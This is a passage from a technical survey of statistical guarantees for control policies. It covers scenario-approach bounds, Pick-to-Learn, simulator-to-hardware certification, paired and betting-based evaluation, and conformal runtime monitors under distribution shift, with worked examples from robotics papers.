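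Pr(V > η) ≤ d / (η(N + 1)).

This bound is simple but requires many more scenarios than necessary. For d = 10, η = 5% and δ = one in a million, it requires 200 million.

Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, found a much better bound:

Pr(V > η) ≤ Σᵢ C(N, i) · ηⁱ · (1 − η)^(N−i), for i from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent runs of a policy that fails with probability η.

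The formula is exact for fully supported problems, which always have exactly d support constraints. To see why, take any d scenarios and let v be the violation probability of the solution they determine on their own. They are the support constraints of the whole sample if and only if this solution also satisfies the other N − d scenarios, which has probability (1 − v)^(N−d). Exactly one of the C(N, d) possible groups of d scenarios is the support set, so

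C(N, d) · E[(1 − v)^(N−d)] = 1.

This equation holds for every N from d upwards, and only one distribution of v satisfies it for all of them, namely Pr(v ≤ t) = tᵈ. The probability that the final solution has a violation probability above η is then

C(N, d) · ∫ (1 − t)^(N−d) · d · t^(d−1) dt, from t = η to 1,

which equals the sum above. Campi and Garatti proved that other convex problems can't do worse than this, so no one can improve the bound without further assumptions. The usual version of the theorem also requires, as *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) explains, that every scenario problem has a solution and that the problem is non-degenerate. Non-degenerate means that the support constraints alone give the same solution as the full sample.

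A standard tail bound turns the sum into a rule for planning. The probability of fewer than d failures is at most exp(−(ηN − d)²/(2ηN)) when ηN is at least d, and the exponent's size is at least ηN/2 − d. It is therefore enough to have

N ≥ (2/η) · (ln(1/δ) + d).

### What the extra samples buy

For d = 10, η = 5% and δ = one in a million, the rule gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or about 953 scenarios. The exact formula needs only 643. The zero-failure rule needs about 270 fresh successes to certify the same limit for a policy that is already fixed.

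The 270 test runs are needed in addition to the data used to design the policy, and they certify the policy only if it passes. If a team has 953 scenarios, it could use 683 for the design and keep 270 for a test. In a fully supported problem with ten variables, the resulting design will fail in about 1.5% of cases on average and has about a 3.5% chance of passing all 270 tests. With four failures, about the expected number, the test would certify a failure rate of at most 8%. If the team uses all 953 scenarios for the design, it can use the exact formula to certify a failure rate of at most 3.4% without a test.

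The extra samples therefore allow the designer to choose the best of infinitely many controllers after seeing the data. In a convex problem, the designer also knows before sampling that the certificate will hold, provided that some controller satisfies every scenario. The number of extra samples depends on the number of variables. With one variable, the exact formula reduces to (1 − η)^N, so 270 scenarios are enough to tune a single gain and certify the result.

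The controller has to satisfy every scenario, including rare ones, so it may be more cautious than necessary. A designer can also combine this approach with fresh tests. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) develops bounds that use both the number of support constraints and the test results.

### Counting the support constraints afterwards

A problem with ten variables may turn out to have only three support constraints, and the bound based on d ignores this. "Wait-and-judge" bounds use the observed number k instead. The designer solves the problem first, counts the support constraints, and then finds the limit η from the equation

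(δ/N) · Σₘ C(m, k) · (1 − η)^(m−k) = C(N, k) · (1 − η)^(N−k), for m from k to N − 1.

With 643 scenarios and δ = one in a million, three support constraints give a limit of 3.8% and ten give 5.9%. The bound for d = 10 is 5% in both cases. Waiting to count the support constraints therefore gives a tighter limit when there are few of them, but a slightly looser one when there are as many as possible.

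This equation doesn't require convexity. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof for any procedure that compresses its data by selecting a subset of the samples that is enough to reconstruct the design. The procedure must also satisfy preference, which means that it still selects the same subset if we remove samples outside it.

In the proof, ηₖ is the limit for a subset of size k. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the procedure, given m samples, selects exactly the first k and produces a design that fails with probability above ηₖ. Two inequalities hold:

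- For each m, the sum of C(m, k) · p(k, m) over all k is at most 1, because it is the probability of a bad design from m samples.
- p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ηₖ) · p(k, m), because the selection survives one more sample only if that sample doesn't expose the bad design.

The error probability of the certificate is the sum of C(N, k) · p(k, N) over all k below N. Applying the second inequality repeatedly gives p(k, N) ≤ (1 − ηₖ)^(N−m) · p(k, m) for every m from k to N − 1, so any weighted average of these bounds is also a bound on p(k, N). The equation for η lets us choose the weights so that each m contributes at most δ/N to the error probability. There are N values of m, so the total is at most δ.

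Paccagnan and Tirlea also construct a procedure whose error probability comes arbitrarily close to δ. It sorts random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the smallest as long as each is below a threshold. A tighter limit therefore needs an assumption beyond preference, such as that the problem is convex and has a known number of variables.

### How far the cruise-control certificate can be trusted

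The cruise-control problem has four design variables: a, b, c and r. A convex problem with four variables could have at most four support constraints, but this one had eight with 100 samples and nine with 500, so it isn't convex. Ait Si and colleagues correctly used the equation based on k, which gives a limit of 4.6% for 500 samples. The bound for convex problems would have given about 2%.

Counting support constraints is harder without convexity. If two identical sequences in a sample both limit the controller, removing either one leaves the solution unchanged, so neither counts as a support constraint, even though removing both would change the solution. The safe choice for k is therefore the size of a subset that reproduces the solution by itself. Ait Si and colleagues write that their nine sequences are such a subset for the sample of 500.

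The solver also has to satisfy the preference condition. This is easy to prove if the solver always finds the best solution overall and breaks ties in a fixed way. Removing constraints never shrinks the set of acceptable designs, so a design that is best for both a small subset and the full sample is also best for every set in between. For non-convex problems, however, solvers often stop at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. The 2026 paper argues that a deterministic solver is enough because it always gives the same answer for the same scenarios. But preference also requires the same answer after the designer removes scenarios that don't matter. Ait Si and colleagues used interior-point solvers, which take every constraint into account on the way to a solution, so removing an irrelevant scenario could lead the solver to a different local optimum. The 4.6% figure may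 well be right, but this argument doesn't prove it.

A more flexible controller with six parameters tolerated a larger disturbance with 100 samples. The text of both papers gives r = 0.078, but a figure caption gives 0.045. Neither paper reports the number of support constraints for this controller, so it has no certificate.

### Neural networks and Pick-to-Learn

None of these bounds helps much with an ordinary neural network. Training isn't a convex problem, and even if it were, the planning rule would require 40 million scenarios for a network with a million variables at η = 5%. Counting support constraints doesn't help either. Standard training adjusts the network slightly in response to every sample, so removing any sample changes the result. That makes k equal to N, and the limit is 100%.

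Pick-to-Learn avoids this by controlling which samples the training algorithm receives. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe the procedure for a fixed collection of N disturbance sequences:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set T.
2. Test the policy on all the sequences outside T. If it obeys the rule on every one of them, stop.
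3. Otherwise, move the sequence with the worst violation into T.
4. Train the policy on T and return to step 2.

The final policy depends only on T, so T is a compressed version of the data. Preference holds because every sequence the procedure picked was the worst one available at the time, so removing sequences it never picked leaves its choices and their order unchanged. The equation for η therefore applies, with k equal to the size of T. If training involves random numbers, the designer has to fix the seed in advance so that T determines the policy.

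This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 1,000 sequences and δ = 1%, the limit on the failure rate is 3.9% if T contains 20 sequences and about 25% if it contains 200. So a network with millions of parameters can get a useful certificate if it learns the task from a few difficult cases.

The procedure resembles SMC-ES, but it uses one collection of sequences instead of fresh situations for every check, and a single δ covers the whole process. The drawback is that the collection must be large. Certifying a failure rate of 1% at 99% confidence with 50 sequences in T requires about 7,900 sequences in total, compared with 459 for a zero-failure check of a finished policy.

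Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on several control problems. In one, a neural network must steer two robots through a narrow opening without a collision, keeping the total penalty for control effort, distance from the target and collisions below 50. They obtained upper bounds on this network's failure rate. An earlier study of the same task, which used a different kind of guarantee called PAC-Bayes, reported none, probably because the calculation would have taken too long. On a simpler task with two parameters and 128 samples, Pick-to-Learn gave an average upper bound of 29.4%, compared with 35.3% for PAC-Bayes. The policy's actual failure rate was 16.4%, well below both bounds.

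Another test used a temporal property that required a drone to reach a target region within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. With 50 recorded wind sequences, Pick-to-Learn certified a success probability of more than 64% on average, while a standard method based on an uncertain model of the system certified 38%, both at 99.2% confidence. By the equation for η, a certificate of 64% corresponds to about seven sequences in T.

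The drone's policy was not a neural network, however, and none of the paper's four applications combines a neural network with a temporal-logic rule. The theory covers that combination, but the experiments don't show how many sequences a large network would need in T. Retraining the network after every addition to T could also take a long time. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest starting each round from the previous network or adding several sequences at once.

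If T becomes too large, the designer can stop early and count the sequences outside T on which the policy still fails. The limit then depends on the size of T plus the number of these failures. The designer can also record the policy after every round and choose the best one afterwards, but this multiplies the error probability by N. Starting with a much smaller δ compensates for this, and usually raises the limit only slightly because the limit depends only weakly on δ.

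All these methods need samples of the disturbances rather than of finished runs, because the designer must find out how each candidate controller would have behaved under the same disturbances. A simulator can replay a recorded gust, but a real drone can't fly through the same gust twice. Ait Si and colleagues (2026) call their method model-free because it needs only measured states. Without a model, though, the designer would have to repeat every sampled disturbance for every candidate the solver tries.

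### Which temporal properties fit

The guarantees depend only on whether each scenario passes or fails, so they cover any time-bounded property, however complicated, whose time limit is within the length of the sampled sequences. But many properties make the problem non-convex. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two routes may go straight through it. The bound for convex problems mainly fits linear systems with a sequence of inputs fixed in advance and a convex target region at each step. Even a simple feedback rule makes the problem non-convex, because its gains multiply one another from step to step.

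This approach doesn't cover unbounded properties. Design also makes the hidden exit problem worse, because the solver doesn't account for anything after the last sampled step. The cruise controller's rule covers only the first two seconds, so nothing in the design prevents a collision in the third second.

The method based on an uncertain model can prove more, but it needs more assumptions and more data. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) divides the state space into small regions and uses samples of single-step disturbances to bound every transition probability. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each transition and a union bound to all of them. If all the bounds hold, the model encloses the real system and the guarantee covers every strategy at once, so the designer can search for the best strategy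 without further correction. The rule can have no time limit, as in "eventually reach the goal and avoid the unsafe area until then", but it can't require recurrence, because the paper's logic only covers rules that a finite run can satisfy.

The union bound requires relatively few extra samples. Estimating a million transition probabilities to within 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 95,600 samples, compared with 26,492 for a single one. The greater difficulty is that small uncertainties in many transitions add up. For a wheeled robot with a million samples, a simple version of the model gave no useful guarantee for much of the state space, and ten million samples hardly changed that. Gracia and colleagues obtained useful guarantees from the same million samples by also bounding the total probability of groups of neighbouring regions. Their method requires known equations of motion and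 disturbances that are independent from one step to the next. Scenario methods allow disturbances that depend on one another over time, such as a gust that lasts for several steps, because each sample is a whole sequence.

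## Robots tested mostly in simulation: when a certificate carries over to hardware

A physical robot can rarely complete thousands of test runs, because someone has to put it back at its starting point each time and every fall may damage it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) that most studies report success rates based on about 20 to 40 trials. Even if all 30 of 30 trials succeed, the zero-failure rule certifies only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

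A simulator can produce a million runs, but they are runs of the simulator, not of the real robot. Chen and Weng faced this problem with three robots: a humanoid that follows joystick commands, a quadruped that must recover after a swinging pendulum hits it, and a wheeled manipulator that must align its arm with a target. How far a certificate from simulation holds for the real robot depends on simulator mismatch, the difference between the simulator and the real system.

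### How small errors add up over a run

Suppose the simulated and real robots are in the same state. The total variation distance between their next-state distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. Let τ be the largest such distance over all states.

Two distributions at distance τ have a probability of 1 − τ in common. We can therefore draw the two next states together in such a way that they are identical with probability at least 1 − τ. As long as they are identical, we can do the same at the next step, so the two runs agree for k steps with probability at least (1 − τ)ᵏ. If a property depends only on those k steps, the runs can give different results only when they have separated. Hence

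|p_real − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ.

For τ = 0.001 and 500 steps, the right-hand side is 0.394. A certificate of 99.9% in simulation then guarantees only 60.5% in reality.

| Steps | Largest possible difference | What remains of a 99.9% certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 60.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.6% |

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this bound for models with finite or continuous state spaces and shows that no smaller bound holds in general. Its example amounts to a simulated robot that never falls and a real one that falls with probability τ at each step. With τ = 0.001, the real robot falls in 39.4% of 500-step runs.

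Such a mismatch is hard to notice. An engineer who sees a single step can correctly guess whether it came from the simulator or the robot at most 50.05% of the time. With a run of 500 steps, the figure is still below 70%.

The bound describes the worst case. Most simulator errors don't push a robot toward failure, and a good controller corrects many of them, so the real success rate may well be close to 99.9%. But τ = 0.001 is a very strict requirement for a machine that moves continuously. If random effects shift a robot's position by about 1 mm per step, the simulator has to predict the average position to within 0.0025 mm.

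### Why any mismatch can void an unbounded certificate

The bound approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, however small τ is. If the simulator is the sealed warehouse and reality is the leaky one, the two differ by one in a billion per step, but the probability of never going over the edge is 1 in simulation and 0 in reality. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three starting states whose step-by-step behaviour differs by an arbitrarily small amount, but from which the system eventually reaches its goal with probability 0, 1/2 and 1.

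They also restate a theorem that bounds the change in success rate in some cases. A state is a dead end if the goal can't be reached from it. If the simulator and the real system have the same dead ends, their probabilities of reaching the goal differ by at most τ times the average number of steps until a run reaches the goal or a dead end. For a task that takes 100 steps on average, τ = 0.001 can change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 50% to 40%.

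The warehouses don't meet this condition because, for the event "goes over the edge", the whole circuit is a dead end in the sealed warehouse but not in the leaky one. To use the theorem, the tester has to know which transitions are possible on the real robot, and simulated runs can't show that.

### More simulated runs do not help

A tester needs 4,603 simulated successes to certify a success probability of at least 99.9% in simulation, at 99% confidence. A million successes raise that bound to 99.9995%, but raise the guarantee for the real robot over 500 steps only from 60.5% to 60.6%. The extra runs reduce the statistical error, which was already small, but don't reduce the mismatch between the simulator and the robot.

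If the tester ignores the mismatch between simulation and hardware, more simulated runs can make a false certificate more likely, because they bring the upper limit on the failure rate closer to the simulated rate, which may be lower than the real one. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive a formula for the confidence that remains when the real failure rate is higher than the simulated one. Suppose a robot fails in 0.5% of simulated runs and 1.5% of real ones. By their formula, an upper limit that should hold with 99% confidence holds with only 67% confidence after 459 simulated runs. After 10,000 runs, the limit is typically about 0.7%, so it is almost certainly below the real rate.

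### Assuming a limit on the gap

Vincent and colleagues propose assuming that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most some number g. The tester calculates the usual upper limit from the simulated runs and adds g to it. For instance, with 459 simulated successes and g = 5%, the certified upper limit on the real failure rate is 6%.

Vincent and colleagues tested this only in the MuJoCo simulator. They built certificates for a simulated ant using one spread of starting states, then changed the spread to represent reality. The certificates kept their stated confidence whenever the assumed gap was at least as large as the true one.

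They acknowledge that g may be hard to choose. Simulated runs contain no information about it. The tester could measure the gap by running the policy on the real robot, but those trials would estimate the real failure rate directly. The assumption therefore saves real trials only if g comes from elsewhere, such as experience with earlier policies on the same robot. Even then, a new policy may rely on a simulator error that never affected the earlier ones.

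### Paired trials

Badithela and colleagues measure the gap instead of assuming it. Their method, SureSim, runs the policy on n real tasks and on simulated copies of the same tasks, then on N further simulated tasks. Write Y for a real score and f for the simulated score on the same task. The estimate is

(average of f over the N extra tasks) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If the simulator is too optimistic by 0.1 on average, Y − f averages −0.1, which cancels the bias.

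In the experiments, a robot arm had to move toy kitchen objects to the right place, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One policy, trained to move a tomato, was tested on other objects. With 60 real-and-simulated pairs and 700 extra simulations, it scored 0.246 on the real objects, 0.188 on their simulated copies and 0.174 on the extra objects. The corrected estimate is 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

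The plain real average of 0.246 has variance Var(Y)/n. With very many extra simulations, the corrected estimate has variance Var(Y − f)/n. Pairing therefore helps if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real score itself. The table applies this comparison to three of their experiments. The last two use π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, with different sets of starting positions.

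| | Tomato policy | π₀, four positions | π₀, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real score | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials alone that would match 60 pairs | 116 | 92 | 29 |

For the tomato policy, 60 pairs are as informative as 116 unpaired real trials. In the last column, the robot succeeded almost every time, so the real scores hardly varied and the simulator mainly added noise. In that case, 60 pairs would be only as informative as 29 unpaired real trials.

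The certified intervals improved less than expected from the variances. For the tomato policy, the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160, and SureSim saved just over 25% of the real trials. For π₀ with four positions, it saved just over 20%. One reason is that a method valid for small samples must allow for the full range of its data, and Y − f can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

Even a perfect simulator may not help. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of runs purely by chance, whatever the task, and the simulator reproduces this with its own random numbers. The real result has a variance of 0.09, but the difference between the real and simulated results has a variance of 0.18. Badithela and colleagues reduced this added variance by using the same random seed in both runs and by averaging the simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one. Averaging removes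 the simulator's noise, but it doesn't show which real runs will fail by chance.

SureSim's guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the paired and the extra tasks come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra objects came from a library of 3D models. In the π₀ experiment with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder to handle, this difference of 0.048 enters the estimate directly as an error, and adding more library objects doesn't remove it.

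A related technique, control variates, multiplies the correction by a coefficient chosen to minimize the variance. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied it to recorded drives and simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. For a measure of the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples. The correlation was 0.995, far higher than for the robot arm. However, Badithela and colleagues found that these intervals can miss the true value too often. The method estimates the variance from the same small sample, and in tests with artificial data, its coverage fell below the stated level as they added simulations.

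*X4Val* (2026) removes the need for exact pairs by training a neural network to predict real outcomes from simulations and data from other settings. The samples in the final estimate must still come from the conditions in which the robot will work. According to Chen and Weng, *X4Val*'s guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

### A gap function learned from data

A single number for the gap ignores the fact that a simulator may be accurate at low speed and poor in sharp turns. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the gap depend on the state x and the action u. If f(x, u) is the next state in a simple model and f̂(x, u, w) is the next state in a more realistic system with random effects w, they look for a function γ such that

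|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for each component of the state. They find it as follows.

1. Choose a grid of states so dense that every possible state lies within a distance r of a grid point.
2. For each grid point and action, run the realistic system for one step 1,000 times and compare the average result with the simple model.
3. Fit a function that lies above all the measured differences and is otherwise as low as possible.
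4. Add a margin for the random error in the averages, and another for states between grid points. The second margin is r multiplied by a limit on how quickly the systems' behaviour changes from one state to the next.

An engineer then uses the simple model to design a controller that withstands any disturbance up to γ. A small wheeled robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs with an earlier controller that ignored random effects, and in none of 1,000 runs with the new one. By the zero-failure rule, the new controller's collision rate from the tested starting position is at most 0.46% at 99% confidence.

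The formal guarantee is weaker than this test. It covers only the average trajectory, which may pass between two obstacles while individual runs hit them. Sangeerth and colleagues put its confidence at 95.95%, but the printed numbers don't support this. Their formula for one of the error probabilities is the variance limit divided by the product of the squared margin and the number of samples. For the robot's first coordinate, this gives 0.007/(0.01² × 1,000) = 7%, but the paper gives 0.28%. With the printed variances, the overall confidence would be about 57%. The proof also applies the error probability to one state and action at a time, although the controller needs the limit to hold for all states and actions at once.

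The realistic system was Gazebo, another simulator, and not a real robot as the title suggests. The method carries over to hardware only if Gazebo matches the hardware. Otherwise, the tester would have to repeat the second step on the physical robot, with 1,000 trials for every grid point and action.

### Simulators that only guide the bets

Chen and Weng use simulators to decide how to bet on each real trial, but count only the real results as evidence. As in the betting tests described earlier, the tester starts with one dollar to bet against each candidate value q of the true average, and rejects q when that dollar has grown to 1/δ dollars. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), by Chen, Mahboob and Weng, had already used a bank of simulators in this way, but produced a single estimate without a certificate.

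Each simulator in the bank supplies a predicted mean and variance for the result of a trial. The program combines the predictions in a weighted average with mean m and variance v, and gives more weight to simulators that have predicted the real results well so far. The stake against q is

λ = κ(m − q) / (v + (m − q)²),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet. As before, a real result x multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x − q).

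Suppose the bank predicts a success rate of 0.9, so that v = 0.09, and we test q = 0.7 with κ = 0.5. The stake is then 0.77, so a success multiplies our money by 1.23 and a failure multiplies it by 0.46. If the true rate is 0.9, one dollar grows to 20 after about 27 trials on average, which is enough to reject 0.7 at 95% confidence. If the bank wrongly predicts 0.5, we bet on failure and lose money on average until the weights shift to better simulators, so 0.7 stays in the interval for longer. If the true rate is 0.7, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.23 + 0.3 × 0.46 = 1 when the bank predicts 0.9, and it is also 1 when the bank predicts 0.5. A bad simulator therefore can't make us reject the true value more often than the stated error probability allows.

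A larger bank of simulators is more likely to contain a good one, but finding it takes a longer search. In Chen and Weng's analysis, the term for this search grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulators, so going from 7 simulators to 756 makes it 3.4 times larger.

They compared the method with nine others that also have valid coverage, on artificial data and on the three robots. On average, it narrowed the certificate by 51.6% ± 16%. With at most 30 real trials the reduction was 32.26% ± 8%, and with at most 10 it was 10% ± 3%. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so a 32% reduction has about the same effect as doubling the number of real trials. A deliberately biased bank of seven simulators still narrowed the certificate by 22.9% on average, but the spread was ± 60%, so it probably widened the certificate in some cases.

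These results are weaker evidence about robot simulators than the averages suggest. For the quadruped and the manipulator, Chen and Weng replayed recorded test results and used banks of generic probability distributions, with no model of either robot. Only the humanoid had a matching simulator, which they ran in three versions with different physical parameters, such as joint damping. Those three versions did about as well as much larger generic banks, and better in the first few trials. Much of the gain may therefore come from starting with reasonable guesses about the mean and variance, which a tester can make without a simulator.

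### When a bad simulator makes a certificate false

| Method | What the guarantee requires | Effect of a bad simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed gap | The true gap is no larger than g | The certificate may be false |
| Learned gap function | Correct limits on variance and rate of change, and a reference system that matches the hardware | The certificate may be false |
| Control variates | A large sample of pairs | Wider interval, though coverage can fall short even with a good simulator |
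| Paired trials | Paired and extra tasks from the same distribution | Wider interval |
| Simulator-guided bets | Independent real trials, with each stake fixed before the result | Wider interval |

The last two methods stay valid even with a useless simulator, which limits what they can prove about rare failures. A robot with a failure rate just above the limit may succeed in every real trial, and the simulator may not reveal the difference, so the argument for the zero-failure rule still applies. With 30 successes in 30 real trials, neither method can certify a failure rate much below 9.5% at 95% confidence, however many simulations the tester adds. In the betting game, the boldest stake against a success rate of q multiplies the money by 1/q after each success. To rule out every success rate up to 99% at 99% confidence, the tester then needs 459 successes, the same number as under the zero-failure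 rule.

Simulators can save many real trials when the tester is estimating an average, such as a humanoid's tracking error. To show that the failure rate is 1% or less, the tester has to collect hundreds of successful real trials or trust the simulator.

### Verified neural policies on real machines

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo took the second approach in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They trained neural policies to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, and certified in simulation, with 99% confidence, that each policy violates its safety limits or misses its reward target in at most 1% of runs. They then moved the policies to hardware without further training. For each machine, they compared a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions, one trained without noise, and a conventional linear controller.

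The table shows how long the real cart took to settle, in steps of a fiftieth of a second. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The second number in each cell is from a test with a powerful fan blowing at the cart.

| Starting distance from target | Linear controller | Policy trained without noise | Policy trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 953 / 922 | 770 / 910 | 58 / 72 |
| 0.20 m | 1,000 / 969 | 699 / 948 | 72 / 86 |
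| 0.28 m | 967 / 118 | 941 / 1,000 | 85 / 62 |

The two neural policies had almost the same certificate in simulation, with no violations and minimum rewards of 448 and 445. On hardware, the one trained with noise usually settled about ten times faster. The certificates did not predict this difference because they covered only behaviour in the simulator, and the policies differed in how well they coped with conditions that departed from the simulator.

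The quadrotor had to fly through a series of points in an indoor cage. Both neural policies completed the course with and without the fan, while the linear controller failed with the fan. All three had performed about equally well in an earlier test in Gazebo, so this second simulator didn't reveal the linear controller's weakness either.

Other policies with an equally strong certificate did not transfer. They came from the first stage of training, before the program had enlarged the set of starting states. The cart policy from this stage, trained without noise, failed to balance the pole. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed the course in Gazebo, where only the simulator had changed. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that a large certified region is essential for transfer and can serve as a measure of readiness. This is plausible, since a policy that can recover from many states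 can also recover from the unexpected states that mismatch produces. But the final policies had also had more training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they transferred because of the larger region or the extra training.

They did not estimate a failure probability on hardware. If each entry in the table comes from one run, the better cart policy succeeded in all six of its real runs. At 99% confidence, this means its failure rate is at most 54%, compared with a bound of 1% in simulation. Certifying the 1% bound on the real cart would take 459 runs of 20 seconds each, all successful, or about two and a half hours of running time plus the time to reset the cart.

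## Policies used in changed conditions: guarantees that allow for a limited shift

Even 459 successful runs on the real cart would certify the policy only for the conditions of those runs, not for a rougher floor. A difference between the conditions of testing and use is called a deployment shift.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces monitors whose guarantee still holds after a deployment shift, as long as the shift is within a limit fixed in advance. During a run, each monitor calculates a lower bound on the run's final robustness score, the margin by which the run will satisfy a rule in signal temporal logic.

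### Bounding the next run from past ones

The monitors use conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound on the next one. A neural network predicts the rest of the run from the part already observed. The prediction may be too optimistic, so the tester calculates beforehand how much error the monitor should allow for.

1. Collect K finished runs that played no part in training the network. These are the calibration runs.
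2. For each one, let the network predict the ending, and subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A large result means that the prediction was much too optimistic.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place (K + 1)(1 − η), rounded up. This is the allowance C.
4. In a new run, subtract C from the predicted robustness.

The result is a correct lower bound with probability at least 1 − η. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors, so it is at most C with probability at least 1 − η. The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, but a poor network makes large errors, which make the bound too low to be useful.

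If the lower bound is above zero, the monitor passes the run, meaning it predicts that the run will satisfy the rule. Here η limits wrong predictions as a share of all runs, not of passed runs. If η = 20% and the monitor passes half of all runs, up to 40% of the passed runs could still violate the rule.

### An average over calibration sets

The place in step 3 must not exceed K, so K must be at least (1 − η)/η. For η = 1%, 99 runs are enough. A zero-failure certificate at 99% confidence requires 459 runs because it gives a stronger guarantee.

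With 99 runs, C is the largest of the 99 errors. If a thousand teams each collected 99 runs and applied their own C to one new run, we would expect about ten of them to see an error above C. But the share of future runs with errors above C would vary between teams, from almost none for some to 3% for others. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the errors vary continuously, the share of future runs with errors no larger than C follows a beta distribution. The chance that this share is below 99% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

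A certificate with confidence 1 − δ applies to the tester's own calibration set. For C to cover at least 99% of future runs with 99% confidence, the tester needs 459 runs, by the same calculation as for the zero-failure rule. The particular calibration set matters less when samples are large. With η = 20% and 2,000 runs, about 95% of calibration sets give a C that covers between 78% and 82% of future runs. Lindemann and colleagues also give a correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the level 1 − η by √(ln(1/δ)/(2K)). For 2,000 runs and δ = 1%, the tester would use the 83.4% level instead of 80%.

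### Adding an allowance for the shift

Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of errors in testing and in use. By definition, no event's probability can differ by more than d between the two, so if C fails in 5% of test runs, it fails in at most 5% + d of runs in use. To keep the failure rate in use at or below η, the tester has to aim for η − d in testing, which means taking an error further up the sorted list.

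The table shows three of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, all with η = 20%. They repeated each one 50 times, with 100 new runs from the changed conditions each time.

| System | Calibration runs | d | Place of C, uncorrected | Place of C, corrected | Coverage in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of an F-16 | 2,000 | 0.142 | 1,601 | 1,885 | Only the corrected monitor reached 80% |
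| One drone in a swarm of five | 500 | 0.172 | 401 | 487 | Corrected results centred above 80% |
| The same swarm, with a rule about communication | 500 | 0.140 | 401 | 471 | The uncorrected monitor fell short of 80% |

In another test, with a target of 70% and d = 0.217, the corrected monitor covered 78%, 69% and 87% of 100 runs with three different prediction networks. The 69% is well within chance variation of the target.

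Zhao and colleagues also built a more cautious version that bounds every condition in the rule at every step, so an engineer can see which condition is at risk of failing. In the F-16 example, it reached 80% coverage even without the correction. In the test at 70%, it covered every run, so its bounds were much lower than necessary.

If d is as large as η, no error in the list is large enough, so the method gives no bound. The drones came close to this limit even though only their reference speed changed, from 6 to 5.9. For a tolerated failure rate of 1%, d would have to be below 0.01.

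The size of the shift also depends on whether one measures it in complete recordings or in prediction errors. In the artificial F-16 example, the researchers added independent noise to each altitude of a single simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for testing and 3.5 for use. Over the 106 altitudes in a run, this small difference adds up to a total variation distance of at least 0.47 between the distributions of complete recordings, far above the limit of 0.2. The method works here only because the prediction errors depend mainly on the last few steps and so shifted much less than the recordings did.

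### How 1% can become 8%

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops the correction for a family of distances called f-divergences. One of these is the Kullback-Leibler distance, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a run's probability in use to its probability in testing, averaged over runs in use. This distance suits rare failures better than total variation does, because it grows a lot when a rare event becomes many times more common.

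Suppose a policy fails in 1% of test runs, and the distance is at most 0.1. If we keep only the information whether each run failed, the distance can't increase, because discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The failure rate q in use must therefore satisfy

q · ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.99) ≤ 0.1.

The left-hand side is 0.099 at q = 8% and 0.101 at q = 8.1%, so the failure rate can rise to about 8%. No smaller limit is possible, because a shift that makes every failing run eight times as common and all other runs slightly rarer reaches it. Measured in total variation, a shift of this size could be as large as 0.22, which would raise the limit to 23%.

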